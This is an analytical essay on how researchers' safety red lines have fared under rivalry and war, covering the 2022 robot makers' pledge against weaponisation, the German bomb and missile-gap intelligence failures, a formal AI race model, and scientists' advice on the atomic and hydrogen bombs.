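# How researchers' safety red lines have held up under rivalry and war

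## What a red line is and what counts as keeping it

In debates about dangerous technology, a red line is a public statement by researchers or their organisation that they will not do or allow something, made before they come under pressure to do it. Physicists have drawn red lines around nuclear weapons, biologists around risky experiments, and engineers around secret ways into encrypted messages. In the last decade AI companies have drawn them too, mostly around weapons, surveillance, and systems they might fail to control.

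*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces AI researchers' idea of a red line to arms control, humanitarian law and the ethics of absolute constraints. The bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines all rest on a claim that some risks call for prohibition, whereas ordinary safety work tries to reduce risk to a tolerable level.

A red line differs from advice, because an adviser leaves the decision to somebody else. In 1949 a committee of American scientists advised against a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, and when the president went ahead, nobody had broken a promise. Much of what people now call "red lines" in AI policy is advice in this sense, because people who sign an appeal for governments to ban something have not promised to do or refuse anything themselves. A prediction is weaker still. A company that expects no customer to want an armed robot has promised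 nothing about what it will do if one does. Someone who states a preference ("we would rather not work for the military") implies that a large enough offer would change their mind.

Legislatures and treaty conferences make laws, and a researcher can obey a law without having promised anything. Laws and promises sometimes overlap. A court can enforce a promise written into a contract, and a treaty against biological weapons binds states, although biologists are the ones who must decline the work.

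The definition also requires the commitment to come before the demand. A refusal first announced on the day of the demand may be brave, but it cannot show whether a commitment survives pressure, because none had been made.

### How a commitment fits together

Two promises that sound alike can hold up very differently under pressure, usually because their commitment structures differ. A promise's commitment structure is whom it binds, what it forbids, what releases people from it, who can change it and what happens if someone breaks it.

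A pledge signed by a physicist binds only that physicist, not his students. A company policy binds the staff, but it binds customers only if the company writes the limit into its terms of sale. A red line may forbid an act (building the thing), a use, or a level of ability in the product. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) explains why the difference matters: a regulator can test for a capability before release, but can enforce a limit on use only after someone has misused the product. One AI researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) complained that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger that prompted it.

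A release clause is a written condition under which the commitment stops binding, for instance that a competitor has moved ahead without safeguards. It lets whoever made the commitment abandon it without breaking their word, but it also lets the least careful competitor decide when that happens. Red lines also differ in who can change them. A chief executive can have a web page rewritten overnight, while nobody can amend a declaration with eighteen signatures, though each signatory can recant. The consequences of a breach range from bad press to a lawsuit, and many red lines specify none.

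### Four outcomes and two questions

A red line is *kept* if its maker honours it, *withdrawn* if the maker openly gives it up, and *broken* if the maker violates it while still claiming to hold it. It is *bypassed* if the maker honours it but others do what it forbids. Withdrawal can look shabby, especially in the same month as a large contract, but it tells the public where the maker stands, whereas a breach leaves them relying on a promise that no longer holds.

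These verdicts depend on wording. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) ties each test of a company's conduct to the exact sentence the company accepted in 2023, which is a sound method. Otherwise, a critic can fault a firm for breaking a promise it never made, and a firm can claim credit for keeping a promise much narrower than the public understood.

Whether the people who set a red line kept it is a separate question from whether the thing they feared happened. A scientist may refuse all weapons work for a lifetime while a colleague builds the weapon. A laboratory may break its promise and join a project that then fails, leaving the world no more dangerous. Even when the feared thing never happens, restraint may not be the reason, since the work may have been too difficult or too expensive. People who argue over whether red lines "work" are often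 talking about different things, one side about whether researchers kept their promises and the other about whether those promises had any effect.

### The robot makers' letter of 2022

In 2022, videos circulated of private individuals strapping guns to commercial four-legged robots. On 6 October, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Boston Dynamics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and China's Unitree responded with an open letter. The letter followed a year of discussion among the firms, according to Open Robotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022).

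Crowe (2022) reprinted the letter in *Open letter pledges not to weaponize robots*. The companies pledged not to weaponise their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software behind them, and not to support others in doing so. They said they would review customers' intended applications "when possible" and explore technical features that might reduce the risk. They added that they took no issue with "existing technologies" that states use to defend themselves.

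This commitment is weak and binds only six firms. It forbids a use, which nobody can check when the product leaves the factory, and loosely requires firms to consider who their buyers are. It seems strict because it has no release clause, but it also has no amendment procedure and no penalty. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) calls such efforts "very narrow in scope" and warns that self-imposed lines may give no legal basis for holding violators to account, though they can apply across borders.

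Armed robot dogs soon appeared in the hands of both the US and Chinese militaries. Martina reported for Reuters in August 2026 that US Marines had fixed a rocket launcher to a Unitree Go1 during an exercise in September 2023. (Kharon, a sanctions-data firm, dates the test to November.) In May 2024 the Chinese army took two robot dogs, weighing about 15 and 50 kilograms, to a joint exercise in Cambodia, Janes reported. Chinese state television showed a robot dog with Unitree's name on it firing a rifle from its back. A Chinese military video from April 2025 showed another armed machine with the logo of Unitree's Go2. In the summer of 2026, *China's newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads* (Udinmwen, 2026) mentioned an armed version of a newer model at joint drills in Mongolia.

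Footage of this kind needs checking. DW found that a widely shared video of Unitree humanoids at shooting practice was AI-generated. The Cambodian footage is much stronger evidence, because China's state broadcaster aired it and a named soldier explained the weapon on camera.

The supplier of the robot dogs remains unknown. Unitree told reporters in 2024 that it had no "contractual or business relationship with any military-related parties", and the NZ Herald could not establish how the army had obtained the machine. In August 2025 the company blamed third parties for every armed modification. Sun, a critic of Chinese industrial policy, thinks Unitree "isn't really lying", because subsidies, university purchasing and seats on standards committees draw a firm's products towards the army without any order or contract (*The Hidden System Turning Chinese Tech Companies into Military Suppliers*,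 2026).

The company's case looks weakest on its sales to universities. In procurement records, Kharon found at least eight university customers with government or military licences for classified defence work. One of them, North University of China, stated in documents from December 2022, two months after the letter, that its Unitree purchase was for "weapon science and technology".

Whether Unitree kept its promise therefore depends on what the promise covers. If it covers only the maker's own conduct, then on the public record Unitree kept it, since neither Kharon nor Sun produced a case of the firm mounting a weapon or selling directly to the army. The line was bypassed because others armed its robots.

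The letter's signatories also promised not to support others in weaponizing robots, and to review customers' intended uses "when possible." That qualifier hardly excuses missing a buyer's own paperwork, which is about the easiest thing for a seller to review. Some doubt remains, because the sale may have gone through a reseller and weapons research need not involve arming this particular robot. Unitree did not answer Kharon's questions about such sales. On balance, Unitree appears to have broken its promise to review customers' intended uses, and it is doubtful that it kept its promise not to support others.

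If the promise also covered customers, so that it read "nobody who buys our robots will arm them", the Marines' rocket launcher alone would break it, and the Chinese footage would be a second breach. Caixin's *Chinese Robot Startup Unitree Gears Up for Market Debut* (2025) noted that Unitree still presented itself as a civilian company in September 2025, so this wider promise would count as broken rather than withdrawn.

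Unitree had reason to know that it could not keep such a broad promise, because a promise that covers customers requires some way to track the product after sale. In August 2022, after Russian media showed what looked like a Go1 with a rocket launcher at a Moscow arms fair, the company blamed resellers and said it could not trace the robot, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese robotic dog maker Unitree distances itself from Russian report*.

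Boston Dynamics partly backs its pledge against weapons by contract. The company explains in *An Ethical Approach to Mobile Robots in Our Communities* that its terms of sale prohibit buyers from using its robots as weapons or to enable weapons. It still works with armies and police forces on tasks such as inspecting unexploded bombs. This is consistent with its pledge, since it never promised to refuse military customers. In a disclaimer for its robot dogs, Unitree asks users to keep to "legitimate purposes", which an army could easily think it is doing, and reserves the right to change the terms without notice.

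The outcome the signatories feared did happen, partly through firms that had promised nothing. RUSI, a British defence institute, reports that a state-linked Chinese company showed a robot dog built for export and carrying four anti-tank missiles at a defence fair in Riyadh in February 2026. This counts even if the signatories mainly feared private misuse, because their exemption for national defence covered only "existing technologies". Armies had still not widely deployed walking robots on battlefields by August 2026, so an armed one was hardly an existing technology four years earlier.

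### Three pressures, and the episodes in order

The robot letter faced, in mild form, the three pressures that recur when red lines are tested. One is belief in a rival's progress, which can exert pressure whether or not it is true. Within weeks of the Cambodian exercise, American lawmakers wanted their own military to examine the threat from rifle-carrying robot dogs, as Shane (2024) reported in *Chinese military's rifle-toting robot dogs raise concerns in Congress*. Another is war. Unitree's robots have begun to appear on the battlefield in Ukraine, according to The Wire China.

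The last is loss of money, access or standing. Sun found in Unitree's share prospectus that in the first nine months of 2025, research and education customers brought in 73.6 per cent of the firm's revenue from humanoid robots, and that it received tax incentives worth about $10.6 million. Turning away universities with military ties would have put some of that money at risk. Selling to them also brought a penalty, but only in June 2026, when the Pentagon placed Unitree on its list of Chinese military companies, which limits what the US military can buy from it. By August, investors valued the firm at about $9 billion.

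The main episodes run as follows:

- **1939–40:** Leo Szilard urges fellow physicists to keep results on nuclear fission out of print.
- **1944–45:** Joseph Rotblat leaves the atomic bomb project, and scientists in Chicago advise against a surprise attack on Japan.
- **1949:** A US scientific committee advises against a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb.
- **1950:** The Science Council of Japan vows never to take part in research for war.
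- **1957:** Eighteen West German physicists refuse any part in nuclear weapons.
- **1972:** States agree to ban biological weapons, without inspections.
- **1974–75:** Molecular biologists halt some gene-splicing experiments until they can agree on safety rules.
- **1985–86:** Thousands of American academics pledge to refuse money for space-based missile defence.
- **2012–13:** Influenza researchers pause work on making bird flu more transmissible.
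- **2016:** Apple refuses to write software that would help the FBI unlock an iPhone.
- **2018:** Google rules out building AI for weapons, a promise it drops in 2025.
- **2022:** Six robotics firms pledge not to weaponise general-purpose robots.
- **2023–24:** AI developers begin to publish levels of AI ability at which they would add safeguards or halt.
- **2026:** Anthropic refuses to let the US military put its AI to "all lawful uses", and the Pentagon designates the company a supply chain risk.

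Such a list can't give a reliable success rate because it over-represents famous cases, and cases usually become famous when eminent people quarrel in public or a promise collapses. Restraint that succeeds quietly leaves few records. A biologist who drops an experiment after talking with a colleague writes no paper about it, and a robot maker that turns away an arms dealer has little reason to publicize the inquiry. Breaches can stay hidden too. In March 2025, China introduced rules restricting what anyone may publish about its military. Austin Wang, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Kharon that even if Unitree knew more about the army's use of its robots, it could not lawfully disclose that information.

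## The argument that a rival will do it anyway

Of the pressures on a red line, belief in a rival's progress is the one that comes with an argument attached. People who drop a commitment for money rarely say so in public, whereas people who drop it because of a rival can present the choice as a duty. The rival-state argument holds that restraint is pointless or dangerous because a hostile state will do the thing anyway. Written out, it has five premises:

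1. The rival is trying to build the thing.
2. The rival is close to succeeding.
3. Restraint on our side will not slow the rival down.
4. It is worse for the rival to have the thing alone than for both sides to have it.
5. Going ahead on our side improves the outcome.

Someone who calls restraint pointless needs only the first three. Someone who calls it dangerous needs all five.

People often infer from a rival's ability to build a weapon that it is trying to. From abroad, a country with good physicists, a stock of uranium and a hostile government looks much the same whether or not it has a bomb programme, and secrecy makes the absence of a programme look like concealment. Defenders of the argument reply that a country that arms against an imaginary bomb wastes money, while one that ignores a real bomb may lose a war. This is a fair answer to anyone who demands certainty, but it would justify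 building almost any weapon a rival might want. Arming by mistake also does more than waste money, because the weapon exists afterwards.

A claim that a rival is close is an estimate of secret work, often made by people with a budget to defend. Even if a slower rival would succeed eventually, when that is ten years away there is time to negotiate or find out more, and little reason to drop a red line this year.

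Restraint can make a difference to a rival, because going ahead can speed the rival up by proving that the technology is possible and creating secrets to steal. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the Allied bomb, passed what he knew to the Soviet Union. But some rivals start for their own reasons. Germany began its wartime uranium project in September 1939, almost three years before the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, formally started.

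People who prefer two holders of a weapon to one usually appeal to deterrence, since neither side can use the weapon without suffering in return. That reasoning suits bombs better than an engineered virus or an AI system that its developers fail to control, because with those a second programme adds a second chance of an accident. A defender can answer that a careful programme may overtake a careless one, but this answer relies on the last premise, that going ahead improves the outcome.

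One objection to this argument is that scientists who join a race seldom decide what happens to the result. Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project for fear of a German bomb and left once he believed there would be none, but most of his colleagues stayed. The reply is that those who work at the front can set an example and have a say. Anthropic's chief executive takes roughly this view in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), warning that not building AI may leave it to authoritarian powers. The reply holds only if the side that goes ahead is more careful than its rival and remains so under pressure.

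Whether a rival is trying and whether it is close to succeeding are questions of fact, and historians can now check the answers in two famous cases.

### The German bomb

In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton wrote to Vannevar Bush, who organised American war research, that he saw no way to catch up with the Germans unless they had missed something or military action held them back. Most of his colleagues agreed. Houghton (2013) found in *The Principal Uncertainty* that American scientists' estimates of the German lead ranged from six months to three years.

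They had grounds for this fear. German chemists had discovered fission in 1938, and a German physicist had discussed its use in a journal the following summer. By 1940 Germany held Europe's only working heavy-water plant and a large stock of Belgian uranium ore. Werner Heisenberg, the country's leading theorist, had toured the United States in 1939, turned down several job offers and gone home. Houghton considers the fear reasonable given what people knew. But most of this evidence concerned what Germany was able to do. The most alarming report of an actual result, that the Germans had achieved a chain reaction, was false and came third-hand. The physicist Leo Szilard heard it from a friend, who had heard it from the son of a German physicist.

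In 1943 the US Army set up the Alsos mission, a unit of soldiers and scientists that followed the Allied armies across Europe to investigate German atomic research. Colonel Boris Pash commanded it. Its chief scientist, the Dutch-born physicist Samuel Goudsmit, had played no part in the Manhattan Project and so could reveal nothing about it if the Germans caught him.

The mission found its best evidence in Strasbourg at the end of November 1944. Pash discovered the physicist Rudolph Fleischmann and five other scientists on his list in the city hospital, dressed as medical staff. They told him little, but they had left their letters behind. Goudsmit read the letters, which were mostly gossip between colleagues, and learned that as of August 1944 the Germans had only recently begun work on a reactor. They had not achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, which the Americans managed almost two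 years earlier, and had separated no useful amount of uranium-235, the form of uranium needed for a bomb.

Goudsmit judged that the Germans were about where the Americans had been in 1940. The Americans who in 1942 had thought they were up to three years behind were therefore about four years ahead by late 1944. Bush told Eisenhower's chief of staff that the army "could take a couple more years, if necessary" to win the war. *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* (Quinn, 2014) quotes a later account in which Goudsmit pointed out that all this happened eight months before the first American bomb test.

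General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, was more guarded, writing in 1944 only that the papers tended to confirm that the Germans were now behind. In April 1945 his officers found about 1,100 tons of uranium ore near Stassfurt, and he told the Army's chief of staff that its capture seemed to "remove definitely any possibility" of a German bomb in that war. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alsos Mission* (2014) reprints his memo and mentions an allegation that a German team tested some kind of nuclear device in Thuringia in March 1945, for which the Alsos mission found no support.

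Germany was not close to building a bomb, and historians still disagree over whether it was even trying. Mark Walker, the leading authority on the subject, thinks the answer depends on what "try" means, because the Nazi state never made the industrial effort a bomb required, but its scientists worked as hard as they could with what they had. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) rejects the claim about the scientists and argues that a German bomb programme "was never started". The uranium project cost an estimated 10 million marks, against 2 billion for the V-2 rocket. Nobody on it produced anything like the memorandum that Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls wrote in a few days in Birmingham in 1940, which set out how a uranium bomb would work. Popp and colleagues have the stronger case, because a physicist who seriously wants a bomb works out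 how much uranium it needs, and the conversations that British intelligence secretly recorded after the war indicate that Heisenberg had not attempted the calculation.

They concede that Germany might just have built a few plutonium bombs by 1944 if it had begun an all-out effort by mid-1940. The effort the Allies feared was possible, but Germany was not making it.

German journals gave the Allies clues about whether Germany was close to a bomb. They published some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many by scientists a bomb project would have needed. Peierls studied this literature for the British in the first years of the war and found it, on the whole, "reassuring". In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the American bomb, examined a German paper that suggested its writers were far behind, and warned that the ignorance might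 be feigned. Popp and colleagues accept that no prudent intelligence officer would have relied on such clues alone.

Fear of a German bomb helped start the Manhattan Project, but work continued after it became clear that Germany had no bomb. By 1944 the project had too much money and momentum behind it for that news to stop it, and the war with Japan was still going on.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, and in October it launched the Sputnik satellite. Many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap", the idea that the Soviet Union would soon have far more of these missiles than the United States. In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird attribute the mistake to Soviet secrecy, thin intelligence, biased analysis, Khrushchev's boasting, and the real success of the Soviet tests.

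The estimates fell as the evidence improved. In 1959 American intelligence projected 140 to 200 Soviet launchers by mid-1961. In June 1961 it put the number at 50 to 100, which officials called "probably too high" in a 6 September memo that the State Department has since published. Later that month, the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) gave a new estimate of 10 to 25. Analysts had used spy planes and satellites to check suspected missile sites, and many had no missiles.

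Air Force intelligence dissented and put the number at about 50. It reasoned that the first Soviet missile had been ready early and had performed well, so the Soviets must have deployed it in substantial numbers. The other agencies concluded that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to field only a few of these cumbersome missiles and wait for a smaller successor. As with Germany, people had assumed that a rival had chosen to do what it was capable of doing.

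Unlike Germany, the Soviet Union really was trying, and it had a working intercontinental missile, but it had built few of them. The same estimate put the number of Soviet launchers for medium-range missiles at 250 to 300, most within reach of NATO targets in Europe, so the correction reassured the United States more than West Germany.

Bird and Bird report that the missile gap actually favoured the United States. By the time this became clear, alarm over the Soviet tests had led the US government to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) concedes that the intelligence estimates of 1957 to 1960 contributed to the crisis but denies that they caused it.

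Rivals are sometimes as capable as people fear, or more so. American intelligence put the earliest probable date for a Soviet atomic bomb at 1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. Western governments also underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme. Houghton observes that scientific intelligence analysts tend to judge a country's progress on a particular weapon by its general scientific standing. American physicists revered German science, and many had trained in it. After the war, American officials assumed that a Soviet bomb was years, perhaps decades, away.

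The factual premises of the rival-state argument are sometimes true, so these cases do not refute it, but they show that people's confidence in those premises is weak evidence for them. A red line designed to lapse when its makers believe a rival is ahead would have lapsed in 1942 because of a German lead that did not exist.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model in which better information usually makes a race less safe.

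Several teams compete to build a very powerful AI system. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's system then works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them, ranging from 0, when a team does not mind who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

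Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let the leader be ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by dropping its own safety just below *s* − Δ, and it would then succeed with a probability of about *s* − Δ. If the follower stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, an outcome the follower values at *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking pays only when

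*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader can therefore take precautions only up to a safety level of Δ/*e*. If it is more careful than that, the follower cuts corners to get past, then the leader does the same, and both continue until the leader's safety falls to Δ/*e*. If the lead Δ is at least as large as the enmity *e*, then Δ/*e* is at least 1, the maximum safety level, so the leader can be completely safe.

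With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety settles at 0.6, which leaves a 40 per cent chance of disaster. The follower then gains nothing by overtaking, because overtaking is worth 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 to it and staying behind is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If enmity rises to 1, safety falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70 per cent, even though neither team's ability to build AI has changed. Both results match Armstrong and colleagues' formula for the top team.

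Averaging over all possible leads shows how information affects the risk of disaster. For two teams with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, their formulas give no risk if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. The risk is one in three if each team knows only its own capability, and five in twelve if everyone knows every team's capability. A team that knows no one's capability has little reason to reduce safety precautions, because each reduction adds a definite risk and only slightly improves its chance of winning. A team that knows only its own capability takes fewer precautions when it is weak, but weak teams seldom win. When capabilities are public, two strong teams can see that they are close, and the leader has to give up safety to stay ahead.

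An exception is that public knowledge can be safer than private when skill counts for little and enmity is low. With *µ* and *e* both at 0.5, the risk is about 67 per cent with public knowledge and 78 per cent with private, though ignorance is still safest, at 50 per cent.

These are averages, and some news does help. The Strasbourg papers revealed a very large lead, and Bush advised that there was no need to hurry, as the model predicts. News that two sides are level has the opposite effect. The model doesn't cover the situation of 1942, when one side was wrongly sure it was behind. Nor can anyone measure *µ* or *e* for real AI companies, so the percentages can't serve as forecasts. The direction of the effects is still useful, in particular that the more each side dreads the other's victory, the more danger both will accept to prevent it.

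### Promises with and without penalties

The teams in this model cannot make promises. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts, Santos and colleagues, 2022) examines a different race in which they can. In its evolutionary model, many teams compete, and each either takes precautions or skips them to go faster at the risk of losing everything. Teams gradually copy whichever behaviour is more successful. Careful teams prosper without any help when the risk is very high, while speed is better for everyone when it is very low. At intermediate levels of risk, all would gain if everyone were careful, yet carelessness spreads.

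A promise with no penalty for breaking it does little in that middle range. A team can sign, benefit from its partner's caution and still skip the precautions, and others will copy it because it does well. Careful behaviour spreads if fellow signatories or an institution penalise those who break their promise. Han and colleagues found this preferable to penalising all risk-taking, which also discourages fast work when the danger is small.

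Under this model, a promise like the robot makers' 2022 letter, which named no penalty, is likely to fail. The lesson is harder to apply to states, because no institution can readily punish a great power and a fellow signatory can punish only the breaches it detects. The record of American intelligence on German and Soviet weapons gives little reason to expect reliable detection.

### Does talk of a race help to create one?

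If fear of a rival lowers safety, then how people talk about the rival matters as well as what the rival does. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued this in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They distinguished the danger of describing AI as a race from the dangers of running one and of somebody winning it, and thought the description alone could make cooperation harder and encourage governments to neglect safety. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence that China was racing to build superintelligence in order to dominate other countries, and that Americans who insisted that it was might bring such a race about.

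The argument has since become blunter. When Amodei called in September 2026 for AI companies to slow down, President Trump responded that whoever wins AI, wins. Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Yet Amodei had also promised that a coordinated slowdown need not end the United States' lead, so he too accepted that there was a lead to protect.

The obvious objection to Ó hÉigeartaigh is that Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones. Such comparisons leave out whatever American companies have not released, so the full gap may be larger. Even so, it is far smaller than the four years by which Germany trailed in 1944, and Chinese competition in AI is now clearly real.

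But China's closeness supports only one of the argument's premises. It does not establish that China is trying to do what Americans fear, because a company can stay a few months behind the best American model simply to sell software. Leavy describes two ways to win: reaching superintelligence first, or supplying the downloadable models that everyone else builds on. According to Leavy, China already leads in downloadable models, and users downloaded its Qwen model three billion times in six months. American companies could lose a great deal of business and influence in a contest for users, but that is a much weaker reason to abandon a safety commitment than a contest for a decisive weapon would be.

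Talk of a race can also make the race worse even when it is partly true. The Soviet Union did have missiles in 1957, but Americans exaggerated their number, which fed an arms build-up that the Soviets then had to respond to. To show that the same has happened with AI, Ó hÉigeartaigh's side would need evidence of why Chinese officials and companies chose their goals and how much American statements influenced them, and comparisons of benchmark scores cannot provide that evidence.

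## Advising against a weapon and refusing to work on it

A scientist who thinks the government is wrong to build or use a weapon can say so or stop working on it. These have different effects, though people often treat both as protest. Advice can stop a whole programme, but only if the state accepts it. Scientists can refuse to work without anyone's agreement, but they withdraw only their own labour, and how much that matters depends on how easily someone else can do the work.

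### The Chicago scientists in 1945

In June 1945, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, wrote to the Secretary of War about the bomb they had helped to make. *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) urged the government to demonstrate the weapon in an uninhabited area before using it on Japan, and to seek international control of atomic power. The scientists thought a surprise attack would make an arms race inevitable.

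They also recommended restraint even if a rival would build the bomb and a race was inevitable. In a passage that Arms Control Wonk (2011) quotes, they reasoned that the United States should then delay the start of the race for as long as possible, because it was ahead and its lead would grow.

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. The government also consulted a panel of other scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, which concluded that no technical demonstration would persuade Japan to surrender, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an online history. On 21 June the committee advising President Truman on the bomb confirmed its recommendation to use it.

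Leo Szilard, one of the seven members of Franck's committee, had earlier campaigned to keep fission results out of print, and now he tried a petition. His draft of 3 July called atomic bombs "a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities" and asked Truman to rule out using them in the current phase of the war, as Mitchell recounts in *The First Nuclear Protest*. The version that Szilard and 69 colleagues signed two weeks later asked only that Truman not use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. Szilard (1945), in *A Petition to the President of the United States*, left the "fateful decision" to Truman.

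Szilard's cover letter to colleagues at other laboratories was more severe. He told them that people were condemning ordinary Germans for staying silent about Nazi crimes, and that American scientists who stayed silent about the bomb would have less excuse (Szilard (1945), in *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*). Yet he asked them only to sign the petition, not to stop work.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser for help countering Szilard, whom the FBI was already following. The petitioners had to send their petition through the organisation whose plans they opposed. Neither Truman nor the Secretary of War saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, and the government kept it secret until 1961.

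### The 1949 report on the hydrogen bomb

Four years later, a group of scientists gave advice that did reach the president. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed one of the two American weapons laboratories in the 1950s, writes in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that the test astonished officials, even though most American atomic scientists had correctly estimated in 1945 that the Soviets would need four or five years.

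The physicist Edward Teller and his allies wanted to respond to the Soviet test by building a hydrogen bomb, which they called the Super. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic explosion, which comes from splitting heavy atoms, to make light atoms fuse. Because the main fuel is cheap, designers can add more of it to make the explosion as large as they like.

The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, put the question to its scientific advisers. Eight of the nine met in Washington on 29 and 30 October, and Oppenheimer chaired the meeting. They did not oppose nuclear weapons. The General Advisory Committee (1949) recommended more work on smaller atomic bombs for the battlefield and supported research on "boosting", which uses a little fusion to make an atomic bomb more efficient. It also urged the commission to study how to produce more bomb material.

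They gave "an imaginative and concerted attack on the problem" of building the Super a better than even chance of success within five years. But all eight agreed it would be wrong "at the present moment" to commit the country to an all-out effort, and they recommended that the government say publicly that it did not wish to build the weapon.

The members were in effect drafting a red line for the United States, and they disagreed about whether it should depend on what other nations did. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and the chemist James Conant, wanted an unconditional commitment, writing that a super bomb "should never be produced" because it might become "a weapon of genocide". The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, preferred to invite other nations to join a pledge. The shared part of the report describes their position as making American restraint conditional on the Soviet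 response. Yet they used harsher language than the majority, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light".

Both groups considered what would happen if the Soviet Union went ahead. The majority argued that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one, and that if the Soviets ever used such a bomb, the large American stock of atomic bombs could do comparable damage in return. They were rejecting one premise of the rival-state argument, that a rival's sole possession of the weapon would be a disaster. Fermi and Rabi added that other countries could probably detect a test from a distance, so a pledge might work without inspectors.

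Most of the commissioners agreed with their advisers, but the commission told Truman that it could not settle the matter itself (State Department, *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*). On 31 January 1950 Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead. He also told the committee not to discuss its reasons. Oppenheimer obeyed so strictly that he stopped discussing policy even with his friend Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb (Bethe, in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*).

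Truman had ordered a bomb that nobody knew how to build. During 1950 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found that Teller's design would need an extraordinary amount of tritium, a rare form of hydrogen. In the spring of 1951 Ulam and Teller came up with a different design, in which radiation from an atomic bomb compresses a separate capsule of fusion fuel until it ignites. The committee supported this design as soon as it heard of it. According to Bethe's *Comments on The History of the H-Bomb*, written in 1954 and published in 1982, Oppenheimer later testified that the committee's members would never have opposed the programme if this had been the proposal in 1949.

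That testimony is hard to reconcile with the word "never". The majority had objected that the bomb would slaughter civilians, and a working design strengthens that objection. Perhaps technical doubt had mattered more in 1949 than the moral language suggests. Perhaps, with the president's decision made and a war in Korea, the advisers no longer thought restraint was possible. They had only given advice, which they were free to change, so their shift does not count as withdrawing a promise never to help build the weapon.

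At a 1954 hearing on Oppenheimer's security clearance, the board's lawyer, Roger Robb, used that advice against him. Questioned about the 1949 report, Oppenheimer said that the opposition had not been unqualified and permanent. Robb read out the sentence with "never" in it, and Oppenheimer conceded that it "opposed the program", as Time's *National Affairs* reported. Most of the board found him loyal but called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. The commission then withdrew his clearance, citing instead his past associations with communists and defects of character, and he never worked for the government again.

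Oppenheimer's advice was only part of the reason he was punished. Rabi had signed the harsher statement, yet he succeeded Oppenheimer as the committee's chairman. Oppenheimer also had a left-wing past and powerful enemies, and his advice gave them something to use against him. In 2022, 55 years after his death, the US government annulled the decision against him.

### Would waiting have been dangerous?

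York argued that the United States could have followed the committee's advice at little risk. He assumed that the Soviet Union would have ignored American restraint and tested a large bomb using some fusion in August 1953, as it did. The Americans would have detected that test and started their own crash programme, with better computers than they had in 1950. York then estimated when each side would have tested a true hydrogen bomb, which designers could make as large as they liked.

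| | What happened | York's "most probable" alternative | York's "worst plausible" alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| First American test | November 1952 | Between September 1955 and April 1956 | Between September 1955 and April 1956 |
| First Soviet test | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |

Even in the worst case, the two sides would have been within months of each other. It takes years to go from a first test to a large stockpile, and the United States had more factories. It would also have had a 500-kiloton atomic bomb, more than twenty times as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki.

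York's "most probable" column depends on a guess that American tests helped the Soviets by showing that a better design existed. Soviet records have since supported him. German Goncharov, who worked on the Soviet bomb from 1952, writes in *The Race Accelerates* (Goncharov, 1996) that by early 1954 Soviet physicists had sketched a bomb with two separate stages. They had little enthusiasm for the idea, however, and had not realised that radiation could compress the second stage. After the United States tested a 15-megaton bomb on 1 March, Goncharov writes, it was "finally clear" that an effective technique existed, and the Soviet team found it within about two months. This is strong evidence because a veteran of the Soviet project has little motive to credit the Americans.

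In a 1990 article reissued by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), Daniel Hirsch and William Mathews argued that the spy Klaus Fuchs could have passed on only Teller's faulty early ideas. They concluded that if anyone gave the secret away, it was the people who had insisted on testing as early as possible.

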